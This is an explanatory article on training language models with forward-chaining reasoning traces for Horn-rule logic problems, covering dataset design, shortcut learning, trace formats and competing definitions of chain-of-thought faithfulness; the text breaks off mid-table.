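# Training language models on forward-chaining traces, and testing whether the traces reflect how the answer was reached

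## Forward chaining, reasoning traces and the meaning of "faithful"

Forward chaining is a procedure for working out what follows from a set of facts and if-then rules. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it has settled the question or no rule yields anything new. Programmers have long used it in expert systems, programs that reach decisions from hand-written rules. More recently, researchers have used it to generate training data for language models. They run the algorithm on many small logic problems, write out each run as text, and train a model to produce the same kind of text before its answer. The text between the question and the final answer is called a reasoning trace, or trace.

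Such problems suit research because a short program can check both the answer and every line of the trace. The program cannot so easily check whether the model got its answer from the trace, because a model may write a flawless derivation and still reach its answer another way. Researchers discuss this as "faithfulness", a word they use in several incompatible ways.

### Facts, rules and queries

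The problems are built from propositions, which are statements that are either true or false. Each can be represented by a single letter. A fact is a proposition that the problem gives as true. A Horn rule has the form "if A and B then C", with one or more premises, exactly one conclusion and no negation. (Logicians use "Horn clause" for a slightly wider class and call this kind a definite clause.) A query is the proposition the solver must decide. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, train small models on this task. Each of their problems also has a label recording whether the query is provable from the facts and rules.

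The solver needs only one form of inference, modus ponens, which derives C from A, B and the rule "if A and B then C". *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of artint.info's online textbook on artificial intelligence, treats a fact as a rule with no premises, so modus ponens covers facts too.

The restriction to Horn rules matters because it keeps forward chaining simple. A rule such as "if A then B or C" would require the solver to explore two possibilities, and a negated conclusion could contradict another conclusion. Horn rules allow neither kind of conclusion, so the solver never has to retract a proposition it has derived.

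One small problem will serve as the running example:

- Facts: A, B.
- Rules: if A and B then C; if C then D; if E then F.
- Queries: D, and separately F.

### The algorithm

Write F₀ for the set of facts. (F with a subscript is always a set; plain F is the proposition in the example.) Each round builds the next set from the last one by adding the conclusion of every rule whose premises all lie in it:

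Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ ∪ { h : some rule "if a₁ and … and aₘ then h" has all of a₁, …, aₘ in Fₖ }

The procedure stops when the query appears or when a round adds nothing. *Learning Language Representations with Logical Inductive Bias* (2023) uses the same recursion and tests a proposition by checking whether it is in the final set. The proof depth of a query is the smallest k for which Fₖ contains it, so a fact has depth 0.

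On the running example the rounds go as follows:

- F₀ = {A, B}
- F₁ = {A, B, C}
- F₂ = {A, B, C, D}
- F₃ = F₂

The answer to query D is therefore yes, at depth 2. The answer to query F is no, because the only rule that concludes F requires E, and E is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule. Forward chaining stops with only A, B, C and D established.

Depth is the number of rounds needed to derive a fact, which can be smaller than the number of rule applications. In a worked example in the artint.info chapter, the facts are d and e, and the relevant rules are "if d and e then b", "if e then c" and "if b and c then a". The first round yields b and c, and the second yields a, so a has depth 2 although its derivation takes three rule applications. The textbook's version of the algorithm adds one conclusion at a time, in any order, and reaches the same final set, but the order matters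 when the run becomes training text.

A query with no proof has no proof depth in this sense. Vompa and Tammet assign it the depth of the last round that derives anything, so F has depth 2 in the example, the same as D. This seems fair, since a solver has to derive every proposition it can before it can safely answer no.

Forward chaining is sound, meaning that everything it derives follows from the problem. Suppose it derived something that does not follow, and let h be the first such proposition. The premises of the rule that produced h entered the set earlier, so they follow from the problem. But if the premises and the rule hold, h must hold too, which contradicts the assumption.

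It is also complete, meaning that it derives everything that follows from the problem. To see why, consider a situation in which every proposition in the final set is true and all others are false. Every rule holds in that situation, because a rule fails only if its premises are true and its conclusion is false, and in that case the algorithm would have added the conclusion. The situation is therefore compatible with the whole problem, so the underived propositions, which are all false in it, cannot follow from the problem. In the running example, A, B, C and D are true in this situation, and E and F are false. The rule "if E then F" holds because E is false, and this one situation is enough to show that F does not follow.

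The run always ends, too, because each rule can contribute its conclusion only once.

Completeness justifies the solver's "no", but that answer means only that the statement does not follow from the problem, not that it is false. Nothing in the running example rules F out, and adding E to the facts would change the answer to yes. Many datasets go further and adopt the closed-world assumption, which holds that the rules cover every case in which a proposition is true, so a proposition that can't be derived counts as false (artint.info, *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*). *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), an early attempt to train language models on rule-based problems written in simple English, labels underivable statements false on this basis. For a plain query like F, the assumption changes what the label means but not the label itself.

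Backward chaining starts from the query, finds a rule that concludes it, and makes that rule's premises the new goals, repeating this until it reaches facts. It examines only propositions relevant to the query, but without a check for cycles it can loop forever on rules that lead back to each other. Forward chaining would halt on the same rules.

### Where a language model can do the work

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is trained on next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to each possible next token given all the tokens so far. To write, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and predicts again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of layers for each prediction. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw information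 from other positions.

Chain of thought began as a way of prompting a model to write intermediate steps before answering. According to *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), the term has since spread to training methods, and in common use it is almost a synonym of "reasoning trace". In direct answering, the model gives its answer without writing any steps first.

A transformer can thus carry out a deduction in the text it writes or inside its layers. Once it has written that A and B give C, C is in its context, and the next prediction only has to find a rule with C as its premise. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) calls this horizontal reasoning and traces it, in a small model, to attention components that search for a matching premise and fetch the corresponding conclusion. The model can also work out C and then D inside its layers without writing either, but the fixed number of layers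 limits the length of such a derivation.

A model that writes a trace can still work out the answer internally, because when it produces the answer it can attend to the original question, with all its facts and rules, as well as to the steps it has just written. Vompa and Tammet found that sufficiently deep small models, when answering directly, came close to their own performance with written steps, though not on problems deeper than those in training. A model that can solve problems of this kind without a trace may well reach its answer without using the trace it writes.

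### Five properties that come apart

Researchers measure three properties from the text alone. Answer accuracy is the share of problems whose final answer is correct. Trace validity is whether every written step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Trace-answer agreement is whether the written steps imply the stated answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022) define validity precisely in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*. They treat a reasoning step as a selection of statements paired with an inference from them. A trace is connected if every selected statement comes either from the problem or from an earlier inference. It is valid if it is connected and each inference logically follows from its selection. In the running example, the step that selects A, B and "if A and B then C" and infers C meets both conditions. A step that selects C and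 infers E is connected, but its inference is incorrect. A step that selects C and "if C then E" and infers E makes a correct inference, but the problem does not contain that rule, so the trace is no longer connected.

Any combination of right and wrong can turn up, as some possible outputs for the running example show:

| Query | Written steps | Stated answer | Accuracy | Validity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
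| D | A and B give C; C gives D | yes | right | valid | agrees |
| D | A and B give C; C gives D | no | wrong | valid | disagrees |
| D | A gives E; E gives D | yes | right | invalid | agrees |
| F | A and B give C; C gives E; E gives F | yes | wrong | invalid | agrees |

A valid trace that reaches the query proves that the answer is yes, but to justify a no, the trace must also include every fact that can be derived. Suppose that for the query D a model writes "A and B give C", stops, and answers no. The step is valid, but the answer is wrong because one more round would have derived D.

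The two remaining properties concern how the model reached its answer, and a reader cannot check them from the text alone. Causal dependence means that changing the written steps changes the answer. Faithfulness means that the trace describes the computation that produced the answer.

A trace can be valid but unfaithful. Suppose a model has learned a shortcut, a regularity in its training data that predicts the answer without the reasoning. In this example, the shortcut is to answer yes if some rule concludes the query and another rule concludes that rule's premise. For D this gives yes, since "if C then D" needs C and another rule concludes C. For F it gives no, since no rule concludes E. Both answers are right, but the model never checks whether A and B are facts. If it also writes "A and B give C; C gives D" before answering yes, the result matches the table's first row, with full marks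 in every column, even though the derivation from A and B had no part in the answer.

Two kinds of change would reveal that this model uses the shortcut. One is to remove the fact B from the question, so that D no longer follows but the shortcut still produces a yes. The other is to keep the question the same and edit the trace to read "A and B give C; nothing more follows". A model that relied on its steps would then answer no to D, while the shortcut would still produce a yes.

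An invalid trace can still be faithful. In the table's last row, the model writes that C gives E, although there is no such rule, and then that E gives F. If the model relied on these lines and took its answer from the last one, the trace accurately records its faulty reasoning. Replacing the faulty lines with "C gives D; nothing more follows" changes the answer to no. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) also distinguish faithfulness, which concerns what the model relied on, from validity, which concerns whether the reasoning is sound, and a trace can have either without the other. For someone trying to find out why a model got F wrong, a faithful but invalid trace is much more useful than a valid but unfaithful one, because it contains the actual mistake.

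### Agreement, dependence and what they leave open

A trace that agrees with the model's answer is not enough to show that the model used the trace to reach it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) illustrates this with a task that has a single written step, using arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. The prompt 2 × 9 − 19 leads to the step 18 − 19, and that leads to the answer 96. A model could compute the answer from the written step alone, which Wang and colleagues call stepwise reasoning, or from the prompt alone, which they call skip-step reasoning. As long as every chain is correct, the two methods give the same answers and do equally well in training. They give different answers only when the written step is edited. If 18 is changed to 30, a stepwise model answers 11, while a skip-step model still answers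 96. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on error-free chains did learn the stepwise method, but their unedited outputs could not have shown this.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) builds the same point into its scoring. A deterministic program computes the answer that the model's intermediate structure implies. The basic score measures agreement, the share of problems on which the model's own answer matches the program's. The stronger score counts a problem only if the two answers match both before and after an edit to the structure. After the edit, the model must therefore give the answer that the edited steps imply, not just a different one.

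The extra requirement is useful because an answer can depend on a trace for the wrong reason. For example, a model might answer yes whenever its trace contains at least two derivations. In the running example, deleting "C gives D" changes its answer about D from yes to no, so the answer depends causally on the trace. But the model is counting derivations rather than following the deduction they describe. Replacing "C gives D" with a derivation that does not reach D would leave the answer at yes, which the stronger score would detect.

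Failure to respond to an edit is not quite conclusive either, because a model might notice the tampering, go back to the rules and derive D again, even though it normally relies on what it wrote. This method also tests only the edits that someone thought to make. In keeping with these limits, *SIFT* (2026) defines faithfulness as a property that no one can observe directly, namely that the computation described in the trace causally produces the answer. Researchers can only approximate it, for instance by planting a decisive cue that the trace leaves out, or by having experts audit the trace.

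*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, describes the ideal another way, saying that the output should come through the trace instead of alongside it. In its strictest version, observation, steps and action form a chain in which each link depends only on the one before. Forward chaining cannot satisfy this literally, because the step from C to D also depends on the list of rules and the final answer depends on the query, and both are in the question. A reasonable version for logic problems would let the model look back at the question for the rules and the query, but require its verdict on what is derivable to come from the written steps.

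### One word, several meanings

Much of the literature uses "faithful" in a different sense from the one just defined. For Creswell and Shanahan, a system reasons faithfully when its causal structure mirrors the logical structure of the problem. They design their system to meet this condition, using one model to select statements and another to draw inferences from them without access to the question. The resulting reasoning is valid as long as the inference model makes no mistakes. Because "faithful" here describes the system's design, a single language model that happened to write the same lines would not count as faithful.

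Others call a trace faithful when it reports the model's internal computation. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) calls traces faithful in this sense because, in its experiments on multi-step arithmetic, models had not settled the answer when they finished reading the question and computed the partial results as they wrote. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also distinguishes studies that test whether the trace as a whole carries the answer from studies that examine relations among the steps within it. The two kinds of study can reach different results because a model might read its answer off the line "C gives D" but have produced that line without using the earlier line that derived C.

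Some papers use "faithful" more loosely. *FACT-E* (2026) defines "intra-chain faithfulness" by the logical dependencies between steps and the correctness of their content, which is close to validity. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses "trace unfaithfulness" for cases early in training where a model's answer does not match its trace, which is a failure of agreement. One of Wang and colleagues' two definitions counts a chain as faithful only if both the step and the answer are correct, but they consider it the weaker definition and say it cannot distinguish genuine step-by-step reasoning from an explanation after the fact.

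These definitions can give different verdicts on the same trace. In the last row of the table, the model goes from C to E to F and answers yes. If it did rely on those steps, the trace is faithful in the sense of Nwadike and colleagues and shows no unfaithfulness of the kind described in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*. But it is unfaithful by the correctness-based definition, and it could not get a perfect *FACT-E* score. Percentages of "faithful" traces from different papers can therefore measure different things.

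## Generating logic problems that cannot be solved by guessing

Written steps are of little use to a model that can guess the answer from surface features of the question. A program generates the training problems, and how it chooses facts and rules determines which features reveal the answer. In the running example, the shortcut for D and F relied on how the rules connect. Researchers have found much cruder shortcuts, such as guessing from the number of rules.

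Most of this work uses SimpleLogic, a family of Horn-rule problems that Zhang, Li and colleagues defined in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). A SimpleLogic problem has 5 to 30 propositions and at most four times as many rules as propositions. Each rule has one to three premises, and the proof depth ranges from 0 to 6. The propositions are adjectives from a list of 150, and a fixed template turns them into simple English about a person called Alice. The adjectives' meanings don't affect the rules, so a problem may contain the rule "If perfect, then lonely".

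### Two recipes

Large problems vastly outnumber small ones, so sampling every possible problem with equal probability would yield very few small ones. Zhang and colleagues calculated that over 99.99% of the sample would have the maximum of 30 propositions and 120 rules. They therefore choose the size first, then generate the problem using one of two methods.

Rule-priority starts from the facts and rules and works out the truth values afterwards:

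1. Draw the number of propositions, then the number of facts and the number of rules, each uniformly from its allowed range.
2. Build each rule by drawing one to three propositions as premises and a different one as the conclusion.
3. Draw the facts at random from the propositions.
4. Draw a query at random and run forward chaining to find its label.

Label-priority starts from the truth values and fits the facts and rules to them:

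1. Draw the propositions and arrange them in levels.
2. Mark each proposition true or false at random.
3. For each proposition above the first level, add a rule that concludes it from one to three propositions in the level below that have the same mark.
4. Add random rules as distractors, but reject any with a false conclusion and only true premises.
5. Take the true propositions in the first level as the facts, draw a query at random, and use its mark as the label.

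Label-priority needs no solver, because the marks are correct by construction. Every true proposition above the first level has a rule with true premises one level down, so forward chaining can reach it from the facts. A false proposition is never a fact, and every rule that concludes it has at least one false premise. Forward chaining therefore never derives a false proposition, since the first one derived would require another to have been derived before it.

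The running example fits this pattern if A, B and E are in the first level, C and F are in the second, D is in the third, and only E and F are marked false. Each rule then connects neighbouring levels, and its premises have the same mark as its conclusion.

More recent experiments often use slightly smaller problems. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) uses 5 to 20 propositions, up to 40 rules and proof depths up to 6. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) also uses up to 20 propositions and 40 rules. Both groups balance the labels by choosing a true proposition as the query with probability one half.

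György and colleagues also generate new problems throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set, so the model cannot succeed by memorising individual problems. This does not remove shortcuts, though, because any regularity produced by the recipe for generating problems will appear in every new batch.

### Near-perfect on one recipe, near chance on the other

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model trained on problems from one recipe could solve problems from the other. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that reads the whole question at once, and trained it to output only the label. Each recipe supplied 560,000 problems, 80,000 at each depth, and they split these into training, validation and test sets. The table gives the accuracy in per cent at four of the seven depths.

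| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Both recipes can in principle produce any SimpleLogic problem, and forward chaining solves them all in the same way. A model that had learned the procedure should therefore be equally accurate whichever recipe produced the problem. Training on a mixture of the two recipes did not achieve this. The resulting model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture, but only 55.2% on a variant of label-priority with more alternative proofs.

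BERT was large enough for the task, since Zhang and colleagues constructed weights by hand that make it run forward chaining exactly. The first layer parses the question, and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. Attention looks up the current truth value of each premise, giving at least 0.8 for a true one and at most 0.2 for a false one. The layer then adds the values of each rule's three premises, with shorter rules padded by dummy premises that are always true. Three true premises total at least 2.4, while even one false premise keeps the total to 2.2 or less, so a threshold between those numbers determines whether the conclusion becomes true. With these weights, BERT solved every problem up to depth 10.

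Suitable weights therefore exist, but training did not find them, and it may not keep them even if it starts with them. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, in which a transformer started with an exact solution to a logic task and further training on examples of the task made it inexact.

The 2022 result is now largely outdated as a measure of what language models can do. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, Elamparithy M and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 SimpleLogic problems of depths up to 11, and it answered all of them correctly. György and colleagues found that small models also transfer between the recipes much better when they train on traces. But the 2022 result still matters for evaluation, because a high score on new problems from the training recipe does not show that a model has learned the procedure.

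Changing only the names can cause a similar failure. Roy and colleagues trained several models on problems with ordinary words, then tested them on problems that used random strings such as "a#d}" instead. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for the smaller of their two BERT models, and from 74% to 55% for BART-Base, another older language model. Lazić and colleagues identify one cause in small transformers. The internal vectors for names that never occur in training become almost identical as the model trains, so it can hardly tell those names apart.

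### Why the number of rules is hard to hide

Adding a rule can create new derivations but cannot invalidate existing ones, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable propositions. In Zhang and colleagues' rule-priority data, the answer was yes for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80. A model could therefore score well above chance by counting the rules without applying any.

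One remedy is to throw away surplus problems until each rule count has equal numbers of yes and no. The cost depends on the share p of the rarer label. Balancing keeps only a fraction 2p of the problems with that rule count, so to keep the dataset's size and its mix of rule counts, the generator has to produce about

k = 1 / (2p)

times as many problems to begin with. At 80 rules, for example, p is 0.073, and 2,322 problems shrink to 339. The worst rule count sets the cost for the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues balanced the counts up to 80, which meant generating ten times as many problems as they kept, 5.6 million in all. Going up to 110 rules would have required more than a hundred times as many.

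Balancing the data helped. At depth 6, BERT trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% before. The original model scored 95.5% on ordinary rule-priority problems but 88.3% on balanced ones, which suggests that it had been using the rule count.

An accuracy of 68.1% is still poor, and other features remained. A yes is more likely when there are more facts, and less likely when the rules are longer, because all of a rule's premises have to hold. These features are much more informative together than separately. Among rule-priority problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer yes. The share rises to 97.5% if the facts and rules also contain between 2.65 and 2.75 propositions on average, and to 99.1% if there are also 58 rules. The value of k rises from 5.5 to 20 and then to 55.6, for just this one combination of values. Zhang and colleagues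 conclude that removing all such features jointly is computationally infeasible.

This conclusion applies to discarding problems, and György and colleagues avoid part of the drawback through the way they choose the query. They fix the facts and rules first, then choose at random whether the query is a true or a false proposition. If every problem contains both true and false propositions, and no later selection upsets the balance, the facts and rules alone cannot predict the label, but features that involve the query still can. For example, in a problem with 80 rules, the few unprovable propositions will tend to be ones that hardly any rule concludes, so a model could do well by counting the rules that conclude the query.

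### Balancing by depth

Proof depth could also give away the answer. Vompa and Tammet found that the number of random problems falls exponentially as proof depth increases, even when every problem has 30 propositions, 30 rules and 3 facts. Without correction, a model would see very few deep proofs, so Vompa and Tammet generate problems until they have 50,000 for each combination of label and depth, a total of 700,000 for depths 0 to 6.

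The depth of an unprovable query is its forward depth, which is 2 for F in the running example. In earlier datasets, it was instead the number of steps backward chaining takes from the query before it fails, which is only 1 for F.

Balancing by backward depth leaves most unprovable problems with short forward runs, so a long forward run is a sign that the answer is yes, whatever the query is. Balancing by forward depth is meant to remove this clue.

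Even so, the full forward run in each group is at least as long for provable problems as for unprovable ones, and sometimes longer. In an unprovable problem of depth 2, nothing new follows after the second round, whereas in a provable one the query appears in that round and further derivations may well follow.

### Pairs with opposite answers

Vompa and Tammet's other remedy is to change each problem slightly so that its answer flips, and to train on both versions. To turn a no into a yes, their program adds a rule that completes a proof of the query at the intended depth. It then deletes an existing rule that concludes the query, so that the total stays the same. Applied to the running example with the query F, this could give the following pair:

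| | Original | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A, B | A, B |
| Rules | if A and B then C; if C then D; **if E then F** | if A and B then C; if C then D; **if C then F** |
| Query | F | F |
| Derived in round 1 | C | C |
| Derived in round 2 | D | D, F |
| Answer | no | yes |

Only one premise has changed. Both versions have two facts, three rules, four premises, one rule that concludes F, and depth 2. A model that relied only on these numbers would give the same answer to both and get one of them wrong.

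Changing an answer from yes to no takes more work in rule-priority problems because the query often has several proofs. The program removes rules or facts one at a time until no proof is left, prioritizing removals that keep the forward run long. It usually replaces each removed item with another fact, or with a rule that has the same conclusion but whose premises do not restore the proof.

Vompa and Tammet measured the effect by computing the correlation of various features with the label. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. These are their figures for rule-priority problems:

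| Feature | Originals | Partners | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Occurrences of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

Problems with many rules usually have the answer yes, while their partners have about as many rules and usually have the answer no. Including the partners therefore almost eliminates the correlation between the number of rules and the answer.

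There is also a simple argument for why close pairs discourage shortcuts. Suppose a model scores each problem by a weighted sum w · φ, where φ lists surface features such as the number of rules and w holds the weights. Let Δφ be the difference between the features of the two problems in a pair. For their scores to differ by at least ε, the weights must satisfy

ε ≤ |w · Δφ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖Δφ‖, and therefore ‖w‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖.

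The more alike the two problems are, the larger the weights have to be to tell them apart, and training methods commonly penalise large weights. The features listed above have the same values for both problems in the example pair, so no weights on them would separate the two.

The pairs improved transfer between the recipes. Because the partners double the amount of data, Vompa and Tammet ran a comparison with half as many originals to keep the total the same. They trained small models on rule-priority problems, with both answers and traces, then had them answer label-priority problems directly. Average accuracy over three training runs was 76.9% without pairs and 85.1% with them.

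The pairs could greatly reduce the accuracy of models trained on answers alone. One eight-layer model scored 87.9% on new rule-priority problems without the pairs and 55.7% with them. Vompa and Tammet suggest that once the shortcuts are gone, such a model may have no usable signal left to learn from. If so, much of the 87.9% came from shortcuts. The drop was much smaller, from 89.2% to 83.3%, when every position in the question could draw information from every other, so the first model's accuracy probably fell partly because the task was harder for it to learn.

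Shortcuts based on how the rules connect can still work on paired problems. The earlier shortcut, for example, answers yes if some rule concludes the query and another rule concludes that rule's premise. In the original version of the example pair, no rule concludes E, so the shortcut answers no. In the partner, "if A and B then C" concludes C, so it answers yes. Both answers are right, so training on this pair would not discourage the shortcut.

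With D as the query, replacing the fact B with E would expose the shortcut. D no longer follows, but the shortcut still gives a yes because the rules are the same. However, forward chaining then derives only F and stops after one round, so the two problems no longer have the same depth. In such a small problem, it is hard to match every feature at once, and fixing one mismatch easily creates another.

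Vompa and Tammet point out a weakness in the combined correlations, which are averages over two groups with opposite tendencies. If a model could tell originals from partners, it could treat a large number of rules as a sign of yes in the originals and of no in the partners, and the shortcut would work again. The example pair has a possible clue for telling them apart, since the partner lacks E and so has five propositions instead of six.

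Pairs are also useful for testing. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) give models two versions of a problem with the same answer and check whether they get both right. Their main problems describe a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and the second version rewords and reorders these statements. With 1,024 people, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs. This test still has a known shortcut, because the query always concerns the people at the two ends of the line. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so one statement about either of these two people settles the answer.

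## Writing the solver's run as text

Forward chaining determines the answer to a generated problem by applying a sequence of rules, and a researcher has to choose how to write that sequence down. The text for the same run can take 18 tokens or 33, include or omit steps that turned out to be useless, and end with or without a statement that the run is finished. These choices determine how much of the deduction appears in the text and how much the model has to do inside its layers.

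### The running example as training text

Lazić and colleagues write each step as the current facts, the rule applied, the new fact and the updated facts. In their layout, the running example with the query D looks like this:

```
Rules: If A and B then C. If C then D. If E then F.
Facts: A B.
Query: D?
Reasoning:
Facts: A B.
If A and B then C.
New fact: C.
Facts: A B C.
If C then D.
New fact: D.
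Facts: A B C D.
Answer: yes.
```

Each full stop stands for a special end marker in the real training text, which uses a different marker for each kind of item.

The model reads the whole text but is trained to predict only what follows the question. When Lazić and colleagues trained it to predict the question as well, it performed worse and made up more in its traces. This makes sense, because the facts and rules are random, so the model can learn little from predicting them. György and colleagues also train only on what follows the question, although they cite studies of other tasks in which models did worse when they weren't trained to predict the input.

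### What it costs to repeat the facts

Suppose each letter, keyword and end marker is one token. A list of n facts then takes n + 2 tokens, a rule with m premises takes 2m + 3, and a new-fact line takes 3. The trace above could also do without the lists of facts, because the question already gives A and B and the new-fact lines supply the rest. The two versions compare as follows:

| Part of the trace | All facts restated | New facts only |
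|---|---|---|
| Lists of facts | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 | 0 |
| Rules applied | 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 |
| New facts | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 18 |

The gap widens quickly in larger problems. With s facts at the start and n derivations, the lists alone take

(n + 1)(s + 2) + n(n + 1)/2

tokens, which grows with the square of n, while the other lines grow only in proportion to n. For 5 facts and 15 derivations from two-premise rules, the lists take 232 tokens and everything else takes 150.

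If the trace lists all the known facts at each step, the model can choose the next rule by comparing the latest list with the rules in the question. Without the lists, it has to gather the facts from the question and every earlier new-fact line. Attention allows this, so the lists are helpful but not necessary. They also make each step self-contained, which suits systems that generate proofs one step at a time.

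A less obvious drawback of repetition is that the model can lose a fact each time it writes the list. A model that reads only the latest list will never recover a fact it failed to copy, and Lazić and colleagues show a model omitting a fact whose name had not appeared in its training data. The extra copies also complicate any test of whether the answer depends on the trace, because deleting C from one line of the example leaves it in several others.

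### Which rule comes first

In the running example, only one rule can add anything at each step, so the order is fixed. In the artint.info example, two rules apply at the start, so a trace may derive b and c in either order before it reaches a.

If the generator picks uniformly at random among k applicable rules, a model can do no better than give each rule a probability of 1/k. Its average cross-entropy loss on that choice therefore cannot fall below ln k, which is about 0.69 for two rules. The model can still learn to write correct traces, but part of its loss will come from the generator's random choices rather than from errors in reasoning.

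A fixed order removes this noise. For example, the generator could always apply the first rule listed in the question that yields a new fact. But then the model has to learn the ordering as well as the logic, and the trace does not show the work of checking that no earlier rule applies.

### Where to stop, and which steps to keep

Lazić et al. and György et al. both stop the run as soon as the solver proves the query. For the query C, the example trace would end after one derivation, and for the query A it would contain only the first list of facts. Stopping early makes the length of the run depend on the order of the rules. In the artint.info example with c as the query, the trace takes one step if the solver derives c first and two if it derives b first.

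The alternative is to derive everything before looking at the query. This makes traces for provable queries longer, but one run then serves every query about the same facts and rules. It also prevents one kind of unfaithful trace, because a model that writes the derivation before it is given the query cannot fit the derivation to an answer it has already reached. The model's answer might still not depend on the finished run.

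A researcher who knows the whole run can also cut it down to the steps that the proof needs. Suppose E were a third fact in the running example. Forward chaining might then apply "if E then F" before it reached D, and a shortest-proof trace would leave that step out. Such a trace is easier to read but harder for a model to produce from left to right, because to skip "if E then F" the model must already have worked out that this rule does not lead to D. Traces of A*, a path-finding algorithm that also explores dead ends, can likewise be kept whole or cut down.

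Trimming creates a worse problem when the answer is no, because there is no proof to trim down to. If the training data gave short proofs for yes and whole runs for no, a useless first step would reveal that the answer is no. The model would have to guess the answer before writing the first step, and the rest of the trace would follow from that guess. Keeping the whole run in both cases avoids this.

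### Writing that nothing more follows

For the query F, the example trace has the same steps as for D and ends like this:

```
Facts: A B C D.
Answer: no.
```

In the samples that Lazić and colleagues print, a trace for "no" simply ends after the last list of facts, with nothing to explain why the run has stopped. The vocabulary of György and colleagues includes a single token meaning that no other facts can be proved. A full sentence would serve too, but neither a token nor a sentence shows the check behind it. To know that the run is over, a solver must establish for every rule that its conclusion is already in the list or that one of its premises is missing. Written out, the check for the example would be:

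- if A and B then C: C is already known;
- if C then D: D is already known;
- if E then F: E is missing.

Writing out the check takes one line per rule, so a problem with three rules needs only three lines, but one with 40 rules needs 40. Omitting the check saves those tokens but leaves the work to the model's layers. A trace for "no" therefore implies the reason for stopping without stating it. A program can easily run the missing check on the finished trace, which would show whether the model was right to stop, but not how it decided to.

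### Markers and names

End markers account for 7 of the 33 tokens in the example trace. They show the model where an item ends, which matters most when a proposition's name consists of several tokens. In experiments with such names, Lazić and colleagues also put "and" between the facts in each list. Long names add many tokens in this layout because it mentions propositions so often, 16 times in the example. If every name had three tokens, the trace would grow from 33 tokens to 71, including the separators. The version without lists would grow only from 18 to 32.

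To a model trained from scratch only on logic problems, letters and English adjectives are all arbitrary symbols at first, but a pretrained model has already learned associations with them. Lazić and colleagues tested how much this matters by fine-tuning (training further) Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on logic problems with 80 single-token names. The model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 training steps when the names were adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were tokens that Google had reserved and left unused. Letters gave the most consistent results across four training runs, perhaps because they were often used as variable names in the pretraining data.

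A model might also answer from what it knows about familiar words instead of from the rules. Dataset designers often prevent this by using invented words, such as "wumpus" in the dataset PrOntoQA, or nonsensical combinations of real words.

### Symbols or sentences

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, compared traces in ordinary English with traces in logical notation. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same problems with the solutions written in four styles:

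- **Natural language:** every step is an English sentence.
- **Structured symbols:** the solution defines a symbol for each object and property, translates all the facts into formulas, and then derives the answer.
- **Filtered symbols:** the same, but with only the facts that the proof needs.
- **Direct symbols:** the solution goes straight to formulas without defining the symbols.

Most of the training problems (9,500) came from FLD, which generates deduction problems in deliberately strange English. One problem includes the fact "This wormhole shines chemoimmunology" and asks whether a certain gingerroot is not catadromous. Its proof assumes that the wormhole is catadromous, derives that an introitus both is and is not macerative, and concludes that the assumption was false. Applying one more rule answers the question about the gingerroot. One step in the proof is "This introitus is not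 macerative" in the English style and ¬C(b) in the symbolic styles.

FLD therefore goes beyond Horn rules. Its solutions are also finished proofs, not records of a search. When a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, the solution template just adds a sentence beginning "The search path has been exhausted". The remaining 3,200 training problems, from PrOntoQA, are simpler and take three steps each.

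Zhou and colleagues assessed the models with their own framework, FineLogic, which measures answers, written steps and internal states separately. For the written steps, it reports the share of solutions in which every step is valid, the share in which every step is relevant (a later step uses its conclusion), and the share in which every step is atomic (it applies only one rule). The table gives Llama's results as percentages. The first row shows the original model with worked examples in its prompt, and Multi-LogiEval is a benchmark not used in training.

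| Training style | Accuracy, FLD | Accuracy, Multi-LogiEval | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 59.4 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
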